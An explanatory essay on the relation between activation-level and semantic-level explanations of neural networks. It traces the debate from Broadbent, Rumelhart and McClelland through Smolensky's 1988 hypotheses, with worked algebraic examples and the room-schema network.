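# Two levels of explanation in neural networks: activation passing and semantic interpretation

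## Units, patterns and levels of description

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Such networks underlie most current artificial intelligence, including the language models behind chatbots, and in the 1980s many psychologists and philosophers adopted them as models of human thought. There are two ways to explain what a network does. One describes the numbers and the arithmetic that turns some of them into others. The other treats patterns of numbers as standing for things (a word, an animal, the position of a chess piece) and explains the network's behaviour by what those patterns mean.

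For four decades, researchers have disagreed about how the two descriptions relate. Paul Smolensky gave the best-known statement of the problem in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), where he argued that exact laws hold only for the numbers. Connectionism models the mind with neural networks, while the rival classical approach models it as a program that manipulates symbols. Smolensky called the level of the numbers "subconceptual" and the level of the meanings "conceptual". Plainer names are the activation-passing level and the semantic level.

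### Units, weights and the update rule

Each processing element is a unit, and at any moment it holds a single number, its activation. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if activity in one unit raises the activation of the next and negative if it lowers it. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them. A unit's new activation comes from adding up all the influences that reach it and putting the sum through a fixed function f:

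aⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Suppose a unit has three incoming connections, with weights 0.6, 0.4 and −0.125, from neighbours whose activations are 1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their influences are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.7. The function f then determines the unit's activation from this sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a step function with a threshold of 0.65. Since 0.7 exceeds the threshold, the unit's activation is 1, but a sum of 0.2 would have made it 0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is smoother and turns 0.7 into about 0.67.

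The function f has to be non-linear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. If f passed the sum along unchanged, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A network with two input units connected directly to an output unit cannot compute "one or the other, but not both" with any choice of weights, even if the output unit uses a step function. Adding a layer of units between the input and the output makes this possible. These are called hidden units because they belong to neither the input nor the output.

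A large network has too many weights to set by hand, so a training procedure sets them. A network with 100 input units, each connected to 100 output units, has 10,000 weights, and a language model has billions. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The designer chooses the examples and the arrangement of the units, but not what each hidden unit will respond to. Smolensky compared the weights to the program in a conventional computer, though training produces them instead of a programmer.

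Modern language models use a more elaborate arrangement called the transformer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes it step by step. The model cuts text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions in the text into later ones, and layers of ordinary units then apply weighted sums and non-linear functions. Attention differs from the simple rule above in that the model calculates the strength of the mixing separately for each text, from the activations. Finally, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. All of this is arithmetic on activations and fixed weights, and a person could in principle do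 it by hand.

### One unit per meaning, or many

An activation pattern is the list of many units' activations at one moment. Mathematically, this list is treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Patterns can therefore be close together or far apart, unlike the symbols in a computer program. The spelling of "cat", for example, doesn't reflect that the word is closer in meaning to "dog" than to "cut".

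*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways of representing things in a network. A local representation gives each thing its own unit, such as one for "chimpanzee" and another for "gorilla". A distributed representation uses a pattern over many units for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Ten units that are either on or off can represent ten things locally, but they have 1,024 patterns available for a distributed representation, though the patterns would be hard to tell apart if a network used all of them.

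The more interesting difference appears when the network learns. Hinton and colleagues used the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose, for illustration, that the pattern for "chimpanzee" is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the pattern for "gorilla" is (1, 1, 0, 1), and that training adds 0.1 to the weight from every active unit to an output unit meaning "likes onions". The chimpanzee pattern now drives that output with a strength of 0.3. The gorilla pattern drives it with 0.2, even though the network has learned nothing about gorillas, because the two patterns share two active units. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights from the units common to all apes fall. This lowers the estimate for gorillas and leaves the liking for onions attached mainly to what is specific to chimpanzees. Under a local scheme, the weight from the gorilla unit to the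 output would have stayed at zero unless the designer had added another mechanism to generalize from chimpanzees to gorillas.

The distributed representations that produce this automatic generalisation are also harder to interpret. One can tell whether "gorilla" is active in a local representation by checking a single unit, but in a distributed one the concept is a pattern across many units. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, came to treat vowels and consonants differently without having a vowel unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, analysis found two characteristic patterns spread across all the hidden units. Hinton and colleagues warned that even when a theorist knows what every unit in a local scheme stands for, the sense of understanding the network can be an illusion, because its behaviour depends on all the influences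 between the units.

Whether a representation is local or distributed also depends on which meanings one has in mind. In a network whose input units mean "has hooves", "swims" and "has fangs", each unit is a local representation of one characteristic, and the same units together give a distributed representation of a horse.

### Marr's levels and the word "implementation"

Researchers who discuss levels in this field usually borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the computational level as the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level as the representations and procedures that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level as how a physical system realises those procedures. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational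 level, it performs addition, which is the right operation because the order in which a shopper presents the goods should not affect the bill. At the algorithmic level, it might hold prices as decimal digits and add them column by column, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it might use gears or transistors to carry out those steps.

Programmers use "implementation" in a similar way. A programmer writes a line such as "total = price + tax", and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that fetch two numbers, add them and store the result. The machine instructions implement the line. Barring a fault, anyone who knows the program can predict the result exactly without ever looking at the instructions, and that is why programmers rarely do look. (Philosophers later gave the term a stricter definition.)

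Ku and colleagues put the units and weights of a neural network at the implementation level, alongside the neurons of a brain. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly treats the study of weight and activation patterns as work at the implementation level. But in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) put the processes inside a network at the algorithmic level and reserve the computational level for symbolic systems such as grammar and logic. Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy co-wrote both this paper and the one by Ku and colleagues, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. Ku and colleagues also concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

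Calling units the "implementation" level can mislead, because the word suggests the relation between a program and its compiled code. If the units merely implement some procedure in the programmer's sense, then a description of that procedure is complete and exact, and an explanation can leave out the units. Smolensky denied this strong claim about how networks work, and putting units in the bottom row of a table of levels does not establish it.

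An older version of Marr's scheme, set out by Marr and Poggio (1976) in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels instead of three, with "mechanisms" between the algorithm and the hardware. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gave adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors, diodes and neurons as examples of hardware. He also showed that the choice of algorithm depends partly on the available mechanisms. For example, someone with digital memory, adders and multipliers will calculate the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, by a very different procedure from someone with a laser and photographic plates. A neural network unit, which multiplies, adds and applies a function, looks much more like one of Marr's mechanisms than like a transistor.

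### Hardware, network and interpretation

Much of the confusion goes away once we distinguish the physical machine, the numerical network that runs on it, and the meanings people assign to the network's states.

A network is distinct from the chips and electric currents that run it. The same weights produce the same activations on a different make of chip, apart from small differences in rounding. A network also differs from brain tissue. Smolensky noted that neurons have positions in space, signal over distance in discrete pulses and use many kinds of signal, while the units of a typical connectionist model have no location and exchange one kind of continuous number. The vocabulary of the time blurred these distinctions. Hinton and colleagues, for example, wrote of "hardware units".

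The same network can be interpreted as computing different functions. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that three units can compute the logical "and". Suppose two input units are connected to an output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 1.5. The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", the network computes "and". If 1 instead means "false" and 0 means "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same network, with the same weights and activations, computes "or". Nothing in the arithmetic makes one reading better than the other. When a network is used for a task, the way people connect its inputs and outputs to the world normally determines how to interpret them. Its hidden units have no such connection, so anyone who wants to interpret them has to find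 a reading and defend it.

According to Keller and Eisenmann, engineers understand the chips that run language models very well, and the software completely specifies the matrix multiplications, but the "cognitive procedure" behind a model's decisions remains hard to identify. Both sides of the dispute over levels ignore the chips and disagree about how the network's matrix multiplications relate to their interpretation as a cognitive procedure.

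### Two questions

The update rule is an exact law at the activation-passing level. At the semantic level, laws stated only in terms of meanings can fail to be exact. Suppose an analyst decides that the network represents "dog" whenever two particular units both exceed 0.5. The patterns (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7) both qualify. A third unit adds half of each activation and switches on if the total reaches 0.7. The first pattern gives 0.85 and switches it on, but the second gives 0.65 and does not. Knowing that the network represents "dog" is therefore not enough to predict whether the third unit will switch on.

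The analyst can handle the third unit by tightening the definition so that "dog" covers only patterns whose average is at least 0.7. But a fourth unit, which receives input only from the first of the pair and switches on at 0.75, will respond to (0.9, 0.8) and not to (0.7, 0.9), although both still count as "dog". Each repair makes the meanings more specific, and if the repairs never end, the meanings become the activations under new names. The repairs may well end, because if training has confined the patterns for "dog" to a tight cluster far from every relevant threshold, the problem cases never occur and the law over meanings holds without exception. So the answer could differ between networks, and between behaviours within the same network.

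Marr pointed out that physicists don't explain the temperature of a gas with a separate equation for every particle. They describe the gas at its own level and try to show that this description agrees with the one in terms of particles. Semantic descriptions of networks might work similarly. Even if there are no exact laws at the level of meanings, these descriptions could be approximately right within limits that someone can work out. A harsher view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ascribes to "radical" connectionists, is that symbolic processing was a bad guess about how the mind works and that science should drop it. Griffiths and colleagues regard the matter as open for today's trained networks. They expect these networks to fall somewhere between simply implementing a symbolic system and being so unlike one that they can't be described in terms of symbols.

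Whether semantic laws are exact or only approximate matters to anyone who needs to know what a trained model is doing. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that researchers can record every weight and activation, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. But a person who asks whether a model is deceiving its user, or whether it refused a request because it took the request to be dangerous, wants an answer in terms of meanings, which a list of several billion numbers does not provide. If exact semantic laws exist for the behaviour in question, an inspector could check the model much as one checks a program. If the laws are only approximate, an explanation that fits every case the inspector tried may still fail on the next, because of differences between patterns that the explanation treats as the same.

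Finding a meaning in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. In these experiments, how accurately researchers could read a property off the activations was a poor guide to how much it mattered for the model's behaviour. It is also unclear what researchers should assign meanings to. Interpretability research began largely with single units. Partly because representations are so often distributed, it moved on to features (directions or other components of the activations that researchers give a meaning), circuits of interacting components, and the geometry of whole populations of units. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding features, breaks each activation pattern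 down into a few active components from a large learned stock. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers train the tool several times, the individual features may change between runs, while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same.

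## 1985–1986: Laws for units and laws for patterns

In 1985, psychologists argued about whether distributed representations were relevant to psychology. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model of human memory in which each memory is an activation pattern over many units and a single set of weights stores all the memories. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent objected in *A question of levels* (1985), a short comment in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. According to *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985), he granted that the brain probably stores memories this way but denied that psychological experiments were relevant to the question.

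### Broadbent's objection

Broadbent assigned distributed storage to Marr's implementation level, along with the physiology of the brain. He held that psychology belongs at the computational level and that psychologists should study what the mind computes. On this view, a memory with one unit per item and a memory with overlapping patterns could implement the same psychological theory in different hardware. He added that a system with localised storage can compute anything a distributed system can.

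Part of the dispute concerned word recognition. In John Morton's logogen model (1969), each word has its own detector, or logogen, which collects evidence that the word is present. People recognise a word more easily if they have met it recently, which would happen if its logogen stayed partly primed. But the benefit depends on whether the person saw or heard the word the first time, and even on the format in which it appeared. Defenders of the model had responded by adding more logogens per word. McClelland and Rumelhart thought a distributed model did better, because any change in presentation that changes the activation pattern should also change the benefit. In such a model, the benefit carries over from print to handwriting to the extent that the two patterns overlap, as learning about chimpanzees carried over to gorillas, so modellers don't have to decide whether the two forms share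 a detector.

Broadbent replied that logogen theory might not need the extra detectors, because a stimulus could leave its effects all along the pathway that processes it. Rumelhart and McClelland did not see this as a problem for their view, and it seems closer to their position than to Morton's. They conceded that distributed models would be hard to distinguish from local ones by experiment, especially from local models that store both individual examples and a prototype (a typical or average case). But two theories can fit the same data without one implementing the other.

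Their main answer was that Broadbent had skipped Marr's algorithmic level, where most psychological theories, including the logogen model, belong. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems people find hard and how performance suffers under noise. A theory of what function the mind computes does not predict any of these. For example, sorting a list of 1,000 items by comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones takes fewer than 10,000. The two methods are equivalent in Broadbent's sense because they return the same sorted list, but timing them would distinguish them.

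Rumelhart and McClelland also thought that facts about the hardware should count for or against an algorithm. They rated a theory of memory poorly if it had to store more separate events than the brain has synapses, or if it needed more than about one serial step per millisecond.

This refutes the claim that experiments are irrelevant. It doesn't settle whether a distributed model is a rival to a local one or the same algorithm in finer detail. On that question, the two psychologists admitted that Broadbent was partly right, and that their models were in some sense at a lower level than the logogen model, though not in Marr's sense.

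### Compilers and physics

Rumelhart and McClelland suspected that most people who raised the question of levels were thinking of programming languages. On this analogy, the logogen model is like a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the distributed network is like the assembly code (the machine instructions) beneath it, so a psychologist would seem to have little reason to study the network.

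They answered that Pascal and assembly code match exactly only when a compiler translated the program from Pascal. Compilers produce a small fraction of possible assembly programs. A program written directly in assembly may have no exact Pascal equivalent, and in science no compiler ensures that the higher and lower descriptions agree. An approximate Pascal version might still be useful.

The absence of a compiler doesn't rule out an exact higher-level description. Any assembly program can be translated exactly into Pascal, with one variable for each memory cell and register and one line imitating each instruction, though the result would be no easier to understand than the original. The argument leaves open whether an exact description exists in terms a psychologist would want, such as words, concepts or rules.

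Rumelhart and McClelland explained how the two levels are related with an analogy from physics, which they credited to Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics treats a ball as one object and ignores most of its internal structure. It agrees with quantum theory over much of its range and is far easier to use, but it fails in some situations. Physicists know when it fails because they understand how the two theories are related. Logogens, prototypes and schemas (stored outlines of familiar situations) would likewise be useful approximations to what goes on among the units. They would also lack sharp boundaries. Logogen theory requires a word to have a whole number of logogens, such as one or three, but a distributed network can have the functional equivalent of "half a logogen".

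A year later, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) extended the argument to rules in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection that became the standard statement of connectionism. A rule-based theory of language learning has to specify exactly when a learner adds a rule, whereas in a network something like a rule can emerge gradually and be only partly present. They pointed out that regular behaviour need not come from applying rules, since planets have regular orbits without applying any. They still thought a symbolic account might be the simplest one for phenomena too complex to model easily with networks, provided that nobody pushed it too far.

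Physicists can say where Newtonian mechanics fails, but Rumelhart and McClelland gave no such limits for logogens or rules. They believed that no higher-level theory could represent the actual algorithms precisely, and they suspected that the idea of an exactly correct higher level came from experience with machines that people had designed to have one. A proper argument requires looking at the equations, which Smolensky did in a chapter of the second volume, "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" (PDP, for parallel distributed processing, was the group's name for its networks).

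### Patterns as coordinates

Smolensky asked whether patterns obey laws of the same form as the laws for units. It's easiest to begin with a network that has no non-linear function, so that each unit's new activation is simply the weighted sum of its inputs. Let x be the list of activations of all n units, and let W be the table of weights, with one row for each receiving unit. One step of the network is then

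x′ = Wx

where x′ is the list of activations after the step.

Now choose n patterns, p₁ to pₙ, such that none is a mixture of the others. Every possible state of the network is a mixture of these patterns in exactly one way, so an analyst can describe the state by giving the strength of each pattern instead of the activation of each unit. If s is the list of strengths and P is the matrix whose columns are the patterns, then x = Ps. Putting this into the update rule gives Ps′ = WPs, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of P gives

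s′ = P⁻¹WPs

The product P⁻¹WP is also a table of fixed numbers, so each pattern's new strength is a weighted sum of the old strengths of all the patterns, just as each unit's new activation is a weighted sum of old activations. The numbers in the table act as weights between patterns. Someone who knew them could predict everything the network does without knowing about its units.

One could even build a second network from this table, with one unit for each pattern. The second network would be local where the original is distributed, and the two would stay in step forever. Even the stopwatch that separated the sorting methods would be no help here, because both networks take the same number of steps. For linear networks, then, Broadbent was largely right, and the choice between a distributed and a local description is a choice of coordinates. (Damage would still tell them apart. Destroying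 a unit in the distributed network affects every pattern that uses the unit, while destroying one in the local network removes a single pattern.)

Two units are enough to see this at work. Suppose that at each step, each unit keeps 0.6 of its own activation and receives 0.2 of the other's:

W = [[0.6, 0.2], [0.2, 0.6]]

If the network starts in the pattern p₁ = (1, 1), both units receive 0.6 + 0.2, and the result is (0.8, 0.8), or 0.8 p₁. If it starts in p₂ = (1, −1), the result is (0.4, −0.4), or 0.4 p₂. The state (4, −2) is a mixture of the two, p₁ + 3p₂. After one step it becomes (2, −0.4), which is 0.8 p₁ + 1.2 p₂. In the mixture, p₁ has shrunk to 0.8 of its strength and p₂ to 0.4, and neither has affected the other.

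That independence depends on the choice of patterns. With (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead, the pattern (1, 0) keeps 0.4 of its strength at each step and also adds 0.2 of it to (1, 1), which keeps 0.8 of its own. The patterns now influence each other, but each new strength is still a weighted sum of the old ones. In a linear network, the law keeps this form for any choice of n patterns, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. Distributed representations often use more patterns than there are units. The same state can then be written as a weighted sum of the patterns in more than one way, so the strengths need some further definition.

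### What the non-linear function breaks

Most networks that interested connectionists kept the non-linear function, and Smolensky called them "quasilinear". Their update rule is x′ = f(Wx), where f acts on each unit's sum separately. For the two-unit network, let f replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged, as many modern networks do.

If the network starts from p₁ alone, both sums are 0.8, f leaves them unchanged, and the result is 0.8 p₁. If it starts from p₁ + 3p₂, the sums are 2 and −0.4, and f turns them into (2, 0), which equals 1.0 p₁ + 1.0 p₂. The strength of p₁ started at 1 in both cases but ended at 0.8 in the first and 1.0 in the second, so predicting its new strength now requires knowing the strength of p₂.

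This happens because each unit belongs to both patterns. Raising the second unit from −0.4 to 0 adds (0, 0.4) to the state, which equals 0.2 p₁ − 0.2 p₂. Correcting one unit therefore strengthens one pattern and weakens the other. In the table below, p₁ always starts at strength 1, and the starting strength of p₂ varies.

| p₂ before | p₁ after, linear | p₁ after, non-linear | p₂ after, linear | p₂ after, non-linear |
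|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Starting from p₂ alone, the state (1, −1), gives an even odder result. The sums are 0.4 and −0.4, which f turns into (0.4, 0), or 0.2 p₁ + 0.2 p₂. If p₁ stood for "cat" and p₂ for "dog", a network that started out representing only a dog would end up representing a dog and a cat equally.

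In this small network, the law that patterns shrink independently is exact as long as neither sum is negative, which is true when the strength of p₂, ignoring its sign, is no more than twice the strength of p₁. Outside that range, the law fails, and the error is easy to calculate. The comparison with Newtonian mechanics needed a limit of this kind, which the 1985 reply didn't include.

The failure also lasts only one step. After that no activation is negative, and since all the weights are positive, no later sum can be negative either, so the simple law holds from then on. Someone who observed the network only after its first step would conclude that the patterns are independent, and would be right about every state they saw. Networks with negative weights may not settle down like this, and the logistic function is curved everywhere, so it has no range in which the linear law is exact. Still,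 the example shows that a non-linear function undermines a law about patterns only if the network reaches states in which the law fails.

### The exact law that remains

The non-linear network still has an exact law for its patterns. The same substitution as before gives s′ = P⁻¹f(WPs), which for the two-unit network comes to

s₁′ = ½f(0.8s₁ + 0.4s₂) + ½f(0.8s₁ − 0.4s₂)

s₂′ = ½f(0.8s₁ + 0.4s₂) − ½f(0.8s₁ − 0.4s₂)

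These equations contain only the strengths of patterns, and they hold for every state. But the expressions in brackets are the sums arriving at the two units. The equations convert the patterns into units, apply the law for units and convert the result back, so they correspond to the Pascal program that imitates each register.

There is no longer a law in which each pattern, like a unit, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function. No choice of weights and function gives such a law for p₁. When p₂ is at most twice as strong as p₁, the next strength of p₁ depends only on p₁, so the weight from p₂ would have to be zero. But with a weight of zero, p₂ could not have raised the result from 0.8 to 1.0.

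If each pattern occupied a single unit, f would act on each pattern separately and the law would still hold. The law therefore fails because distributed patterns are combined with a non-linear function, and a connectionist can't easily give up either. Overlapping patterns produce the automatic generalisation, and extra layers add nothing without the non-linear function. Rumelhart and McClelland linked non-linearity to emergence in the same book. They wrote that a diamond's hardness is not a property of any carbon atom, and that it remains unexplained until someone shows how the atoms line up. They expected higher-level laws of thought to need the same kind of explanation, based on how units interact.

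The algebra limits only laws that give the strength of every pattern at every step. Less ambitious laws can be both simple and exact. In the two-unit network, for instance, p₂ is never stronger than p₁ after a step, whatever the starting state, because neither activation is negative. This law refers only to patterns, but it doesn't give the strength of either one. The algebra also leaves open whether higher-level quantities other than the strengths of fixed patterns could obey a simple and complete law. Smolensky later put the difficulty in practical terms. A network's definition specifies how units interact, but an analyst has to work out how patterns interact, and can typically do so only approximately.

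The loss of the simple law matters a good deal for Broadbent's claim about evidence, because a local model with one ordinary unit per pattern can no longer copy the distributed model step for step. The two can therefore make different predictions about what happens when several patterns are active together. Rumelhart and McClelland's example was ACT*, John R. Anderson's theory of thought as the application of many condition–action rules. ACT* assumes that the mind can compare many such rules with a situation at once, without interference. Networks generally do show interference, or "crosstalk", when they process several patterns in parallel, and so do people. This doesn't prove that the mind is a distributed network, since linear networks can also mix their patterns and a symbolic theorist could add interference by hand. But that theorist would have to specify how much interference occurs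 and when, whereas in a network the weights and the function f determine both.

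## 1988: Smolensky's claim that the exact account lies below the level of concepts

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky built a general hypothesis about the mind on the algebra of 1986, which concerned one kind of network. He wanted to establish what connectionists would be committed to if they were right, and why networks would then be more than hardware for running a symbolic program. He did not argue that connectionism was true. He thought it "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level cognitive tasks, and he expected any substantial empirical test to be at least a decade away.

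### Rules and skills

A novice solves physics problems by following written rules one at a time, while an expert often sees the answer at once. Smolensky attributed the novice's behaviour to a "conscious rule interpreter", which carries out instructions expressed in language, and the expert's to an "intuitive processor". He thought the intuitive processor was responsible for nearly all skilled performance, including perception, fluent speech and practised movement, and his main hypotheses are only about this processor.

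Traditional cognitive science assumed that intuition also works by rules, though unconsciously, and that the symbols in those rules stand for the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky saw no need for this assumption. Rules stated in words suit science and law because many people can read them, check one another's conclusions and apply them with little experience. An expert's intuition is private and fallible and depends on long experience, so it may need a different kind of description. He also argued that the assumption had led to programs too brittle to match human experts, and that nobody had found a practical way to write down common sense as rules.

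### The three hypotheses

Smolensky proposed three hypotheses, numbered 8a, 8b and 8c, in place of unconscious rules. According to 8a, the state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and a differential equation gives the rate at which each number is changing at that moment. The weights are constants in this equation and hold the system's knowledge. If the system learns, a second differential equation governs how the weights change.

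Hypothesis 8a doesn't specify what the units mean. A network could satisfy it with one unit for each word and weights that reflect how strongly people associate the words. Smolensky thought such a network might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Symbolic programs can do complex tasks because they apply complex operations to symbols with simple meanings. Units can only do simple arithmetic, so he concluded that the complexity must lie in how units relate to concepts. He therefore proposed hypothesis 8b, that conscious concepts are represented by patterns of activation over many units and that each unit takes part in many such patterns.

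Smolensky did not prove this step. A large enough network of threshold units can compute any logical function, so his case depends on how large a network with one unit per concept would have to be.

According to Hypothesis 8c, complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are "generally tractable" only at the level of units. Descriptions in terms of concepts are still possible, but each will lack at least one of those three qualities.

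### What the words in 8c add

Patterns p₁ and p₂ in the previous section's two-unit network can show what the words "complete", "formal" and "precise" each exclude. The law that p₂ is never stronger than p₁ after a step is formal and precise, but incomplete, because it doesn't give the strength of either pattern. The law that each pattern shrinks independently is complete and formal, but imprecise, because it fails in some states. The remark that "the two patterns interfere when p₂ is strong" is informal, because nobody could calculate anything from it. Smolensky also counted any theory of "competence" as imprecise, because such a theory describes what a system would do without limits on time or memory.

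"Tractable" is the most important word in 8c, because without it the same network would provide a counterexample. The network has a law, s′ = P⁻¹f(WPs), that contains only the strengths of patterns, holds in every state, and is complete, formal and precise. When commentators raised a similar point, Smolensky replied that he was asking whether such accounts were tractable enough for scientists to build models, make predictions and give explanations, not whether they existed in principle.

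This reply needs more detail than he gave it. The pattern law takes at most one more matrix multiplication per step than the unit law, so it is hardly intractable in the sense of needing too much computation. The problem is that it is only the unit law rewritten. "Tractable" therefore has to mean something like "usable without going back to the units". That is a reasonable demand, but it makes 8c harder to test, because people may disagree about whether a proposed law of concepts is only a unit law rewritten.

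The word "generally" in 8c allows for exceptions, such as linear networks. When Smolensky summarizes the three hypotheses in one sentence, he omits both "generally" and "tractable" and denies that the intuitive processor has a complete, formal and precise description in terms of concepts. Taken literally, this summary is false of any network whose meaningful patterns can serve as coordinates, so 8c is the version worth defending.

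### The semantic shift

In a symbolic program, the rules operate on the same items that carry meaning. Suppose a program contains the rule "if something is a bird, conclude that it has wings". The symbol for "bird" stands for birds, and the program checks for that symbol when it applies the rule. The program's rules are therefore also exact laws about what it represents. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky later traced this arrangement to Alan Turing and described it as the assumption that thought is computation over ideas.

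In a distributed network, the update rule operates on single activations, but "bird" is a pattern over many units, and no rule in the network's definition takes that pattern as its input. As the two-unit network showed, patterns no longer follow the simple law when the function is non-linear. The argument depends on this non-linearity, because a linear network can satisfy 8a and 8b and still have simple, exact laws for its patterns. Hypothesis 8c therefore doesn't follow from the other two.

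The separation also changes what counts as an explanation. A chess program has one part that generates moves and another that evaluates them. Below these are list-handling routines that have nothing to do with chess. Because the routines carry out the chess-level steps exactly, the program's play can be explained without describing them. Smolensky, who took this analysis from the philosopher John Haugeland, argued that an accurate explanation of a distributed network must instead go down to units whose meanings differ from the concepts used to describe the behaviour being explained. He called this change of subject matter a semantic shift and compared it to explaining heat by the motion of molecules.

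Smolensky's example was a model by Rumelhart and McClelland that turns English verbs into their past tense. A description in terms of concepts mentions "go" and "went", but the model's units stand for features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which describe sounds in the context of their neighbours. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, then "went" again. This is puzzling if they have stored the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went". But in the network, the weights that produce "went" are also used for every other verb. They produce the right form while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular, and stop doing so when training on many regular verbs shifts them towards "-ed".

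Smolensky argued that to predict a system's behaviour, one can ignore everything beneath the highest level that has an exact description. In a symbolic program that is the level of concepts, so a psychologist can ignore how the machine carries out the program. In a distributed network it is the level of units, so one can ignore how a chip or a brain realises the units, but not the units themselves. In this sense, he considered the activation-passing level more than hardware.

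The argument also answers the objection that networks offer nothing new because an ordinary computer can simulate them. The symbols in such a simulation stand for activations and weights, so the simulation does not provide a symbolic theory of birds or verbs.

Smolensky again compared symbolic theories to Newtonian mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics. This time he added that connectionists should work out where the symbolic approximation is valid and explain why, and he gave two examples of how they might do it.

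### A bathroom without a bathroom unit

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues built a network of 40 units, each standing for a descriptor of a room, such as "oven", "bathtub" or "very small". They asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and say which descriptors applied. This gave them 80 descriptions, 16 for each type of room. The network had no hidden units, and no unit stood for a type of room.

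They calculated the weights directly from these descriptions instead of training the network. For any two descriptors,

w = ln [P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only the first) × P(only the second))]

where each P is the proportion of descriptions in which that combination occurs. Suppose 14 of the 80 rooms have an oven and a refrigerator, one has only an oven, one has only a refrigerator, and 64 have neither. The fraction is then 14 × 64 / (1 × 1) = 896, and its logarithm gives a strong positive weight of about 6.8. Descriptors that occur independently get a weight of zero, and descriptors that rarely occur together get a negative one.

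Each weight acts as a soft constraint. An oven is evidence for a refrigerator, but enough evidence on the other side can override it. To measure how well a whole state satisfies the constraints, Rumelhart and colleagues added up the contributions of all the pairs of units and all the inputs:

H = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ + Σ bᵢ aᵢ

The first sum counts each pair once, and bᵢ is a constant bias for unit i plus any input from outside. They called this quantity "goodness of fit". Smolensky's *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* (1986) developed a theory around a similar measure, which he called harmony.

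The units change one at a time. A unit's activation rises if its total input is positive and falls if that input is negative. The part of H that depends on unit i is aᵢ multiplied by its total input, so every change either raises H or leaves it the same. The changes continue until H reaches a local maximum, although no unit has access to the value of H.

Windows and drapes show how this fills in missing information. Suppose the network is in its typical office state, where adding only a window or only drapes would change H by −2, and the weight between the two is 3.5. Adding both would then change H by −2 − 2 + 3.5 = −0.5. Rumelhart and colleagues found this pattern in their network, where an office with neither had slightly higher harmony than one with both, and an office with only one had lower harmony than either. If someone holds the window unit on, switching on the drapes unit raises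 H by 1.5, so the network adds drapes.

Psychologists had explained such inferences with schemas, which contain default values for details that nobody has mentioned. The room network behaves as if it had schemas. When Rumelhart and colleagues kept the units for "ceiling" and "oven" switched on, the network also turned on "sink", "refrigerator", "toaster", "small" and other descriptors, and settled into a state describing a typical kitchen. Its 40 units, each either on or off, have about 1.1 trillion possible states. But when the researchers kept only one descriptor besides "ceiling" switched on, the network settled into one of just five states, each describing a typical example of one type of room. Smolensky noted that removing the bathtub from the typical bathroom distinctly lowers the state's harmony.

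The description in terms of five schemas works less well when the cues conflict. The typical bedroom is "medium" and the typical living room "very large". When Rumelhart and colleagues held both "bed" and "sofa" on, the network settled on "large" and added an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, a result they described as a large, fancy bedroom. A list of the five schemas and their defaults doesn't predict this room, because the outcome depends on all the weights. Smolensky called the schemas "informal, approximate descriptions" and said one might even consider them metaphorical.

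The five peaks are unsurprising, since the researchers had asked about five types of room. They said their survey was not a formal experiment and that they had slightly altered the data to emphasise certain points. The network shows how something like a schema could exist without being stored anywhere, but it is not evidence that people's knowledge of rooms works this way.

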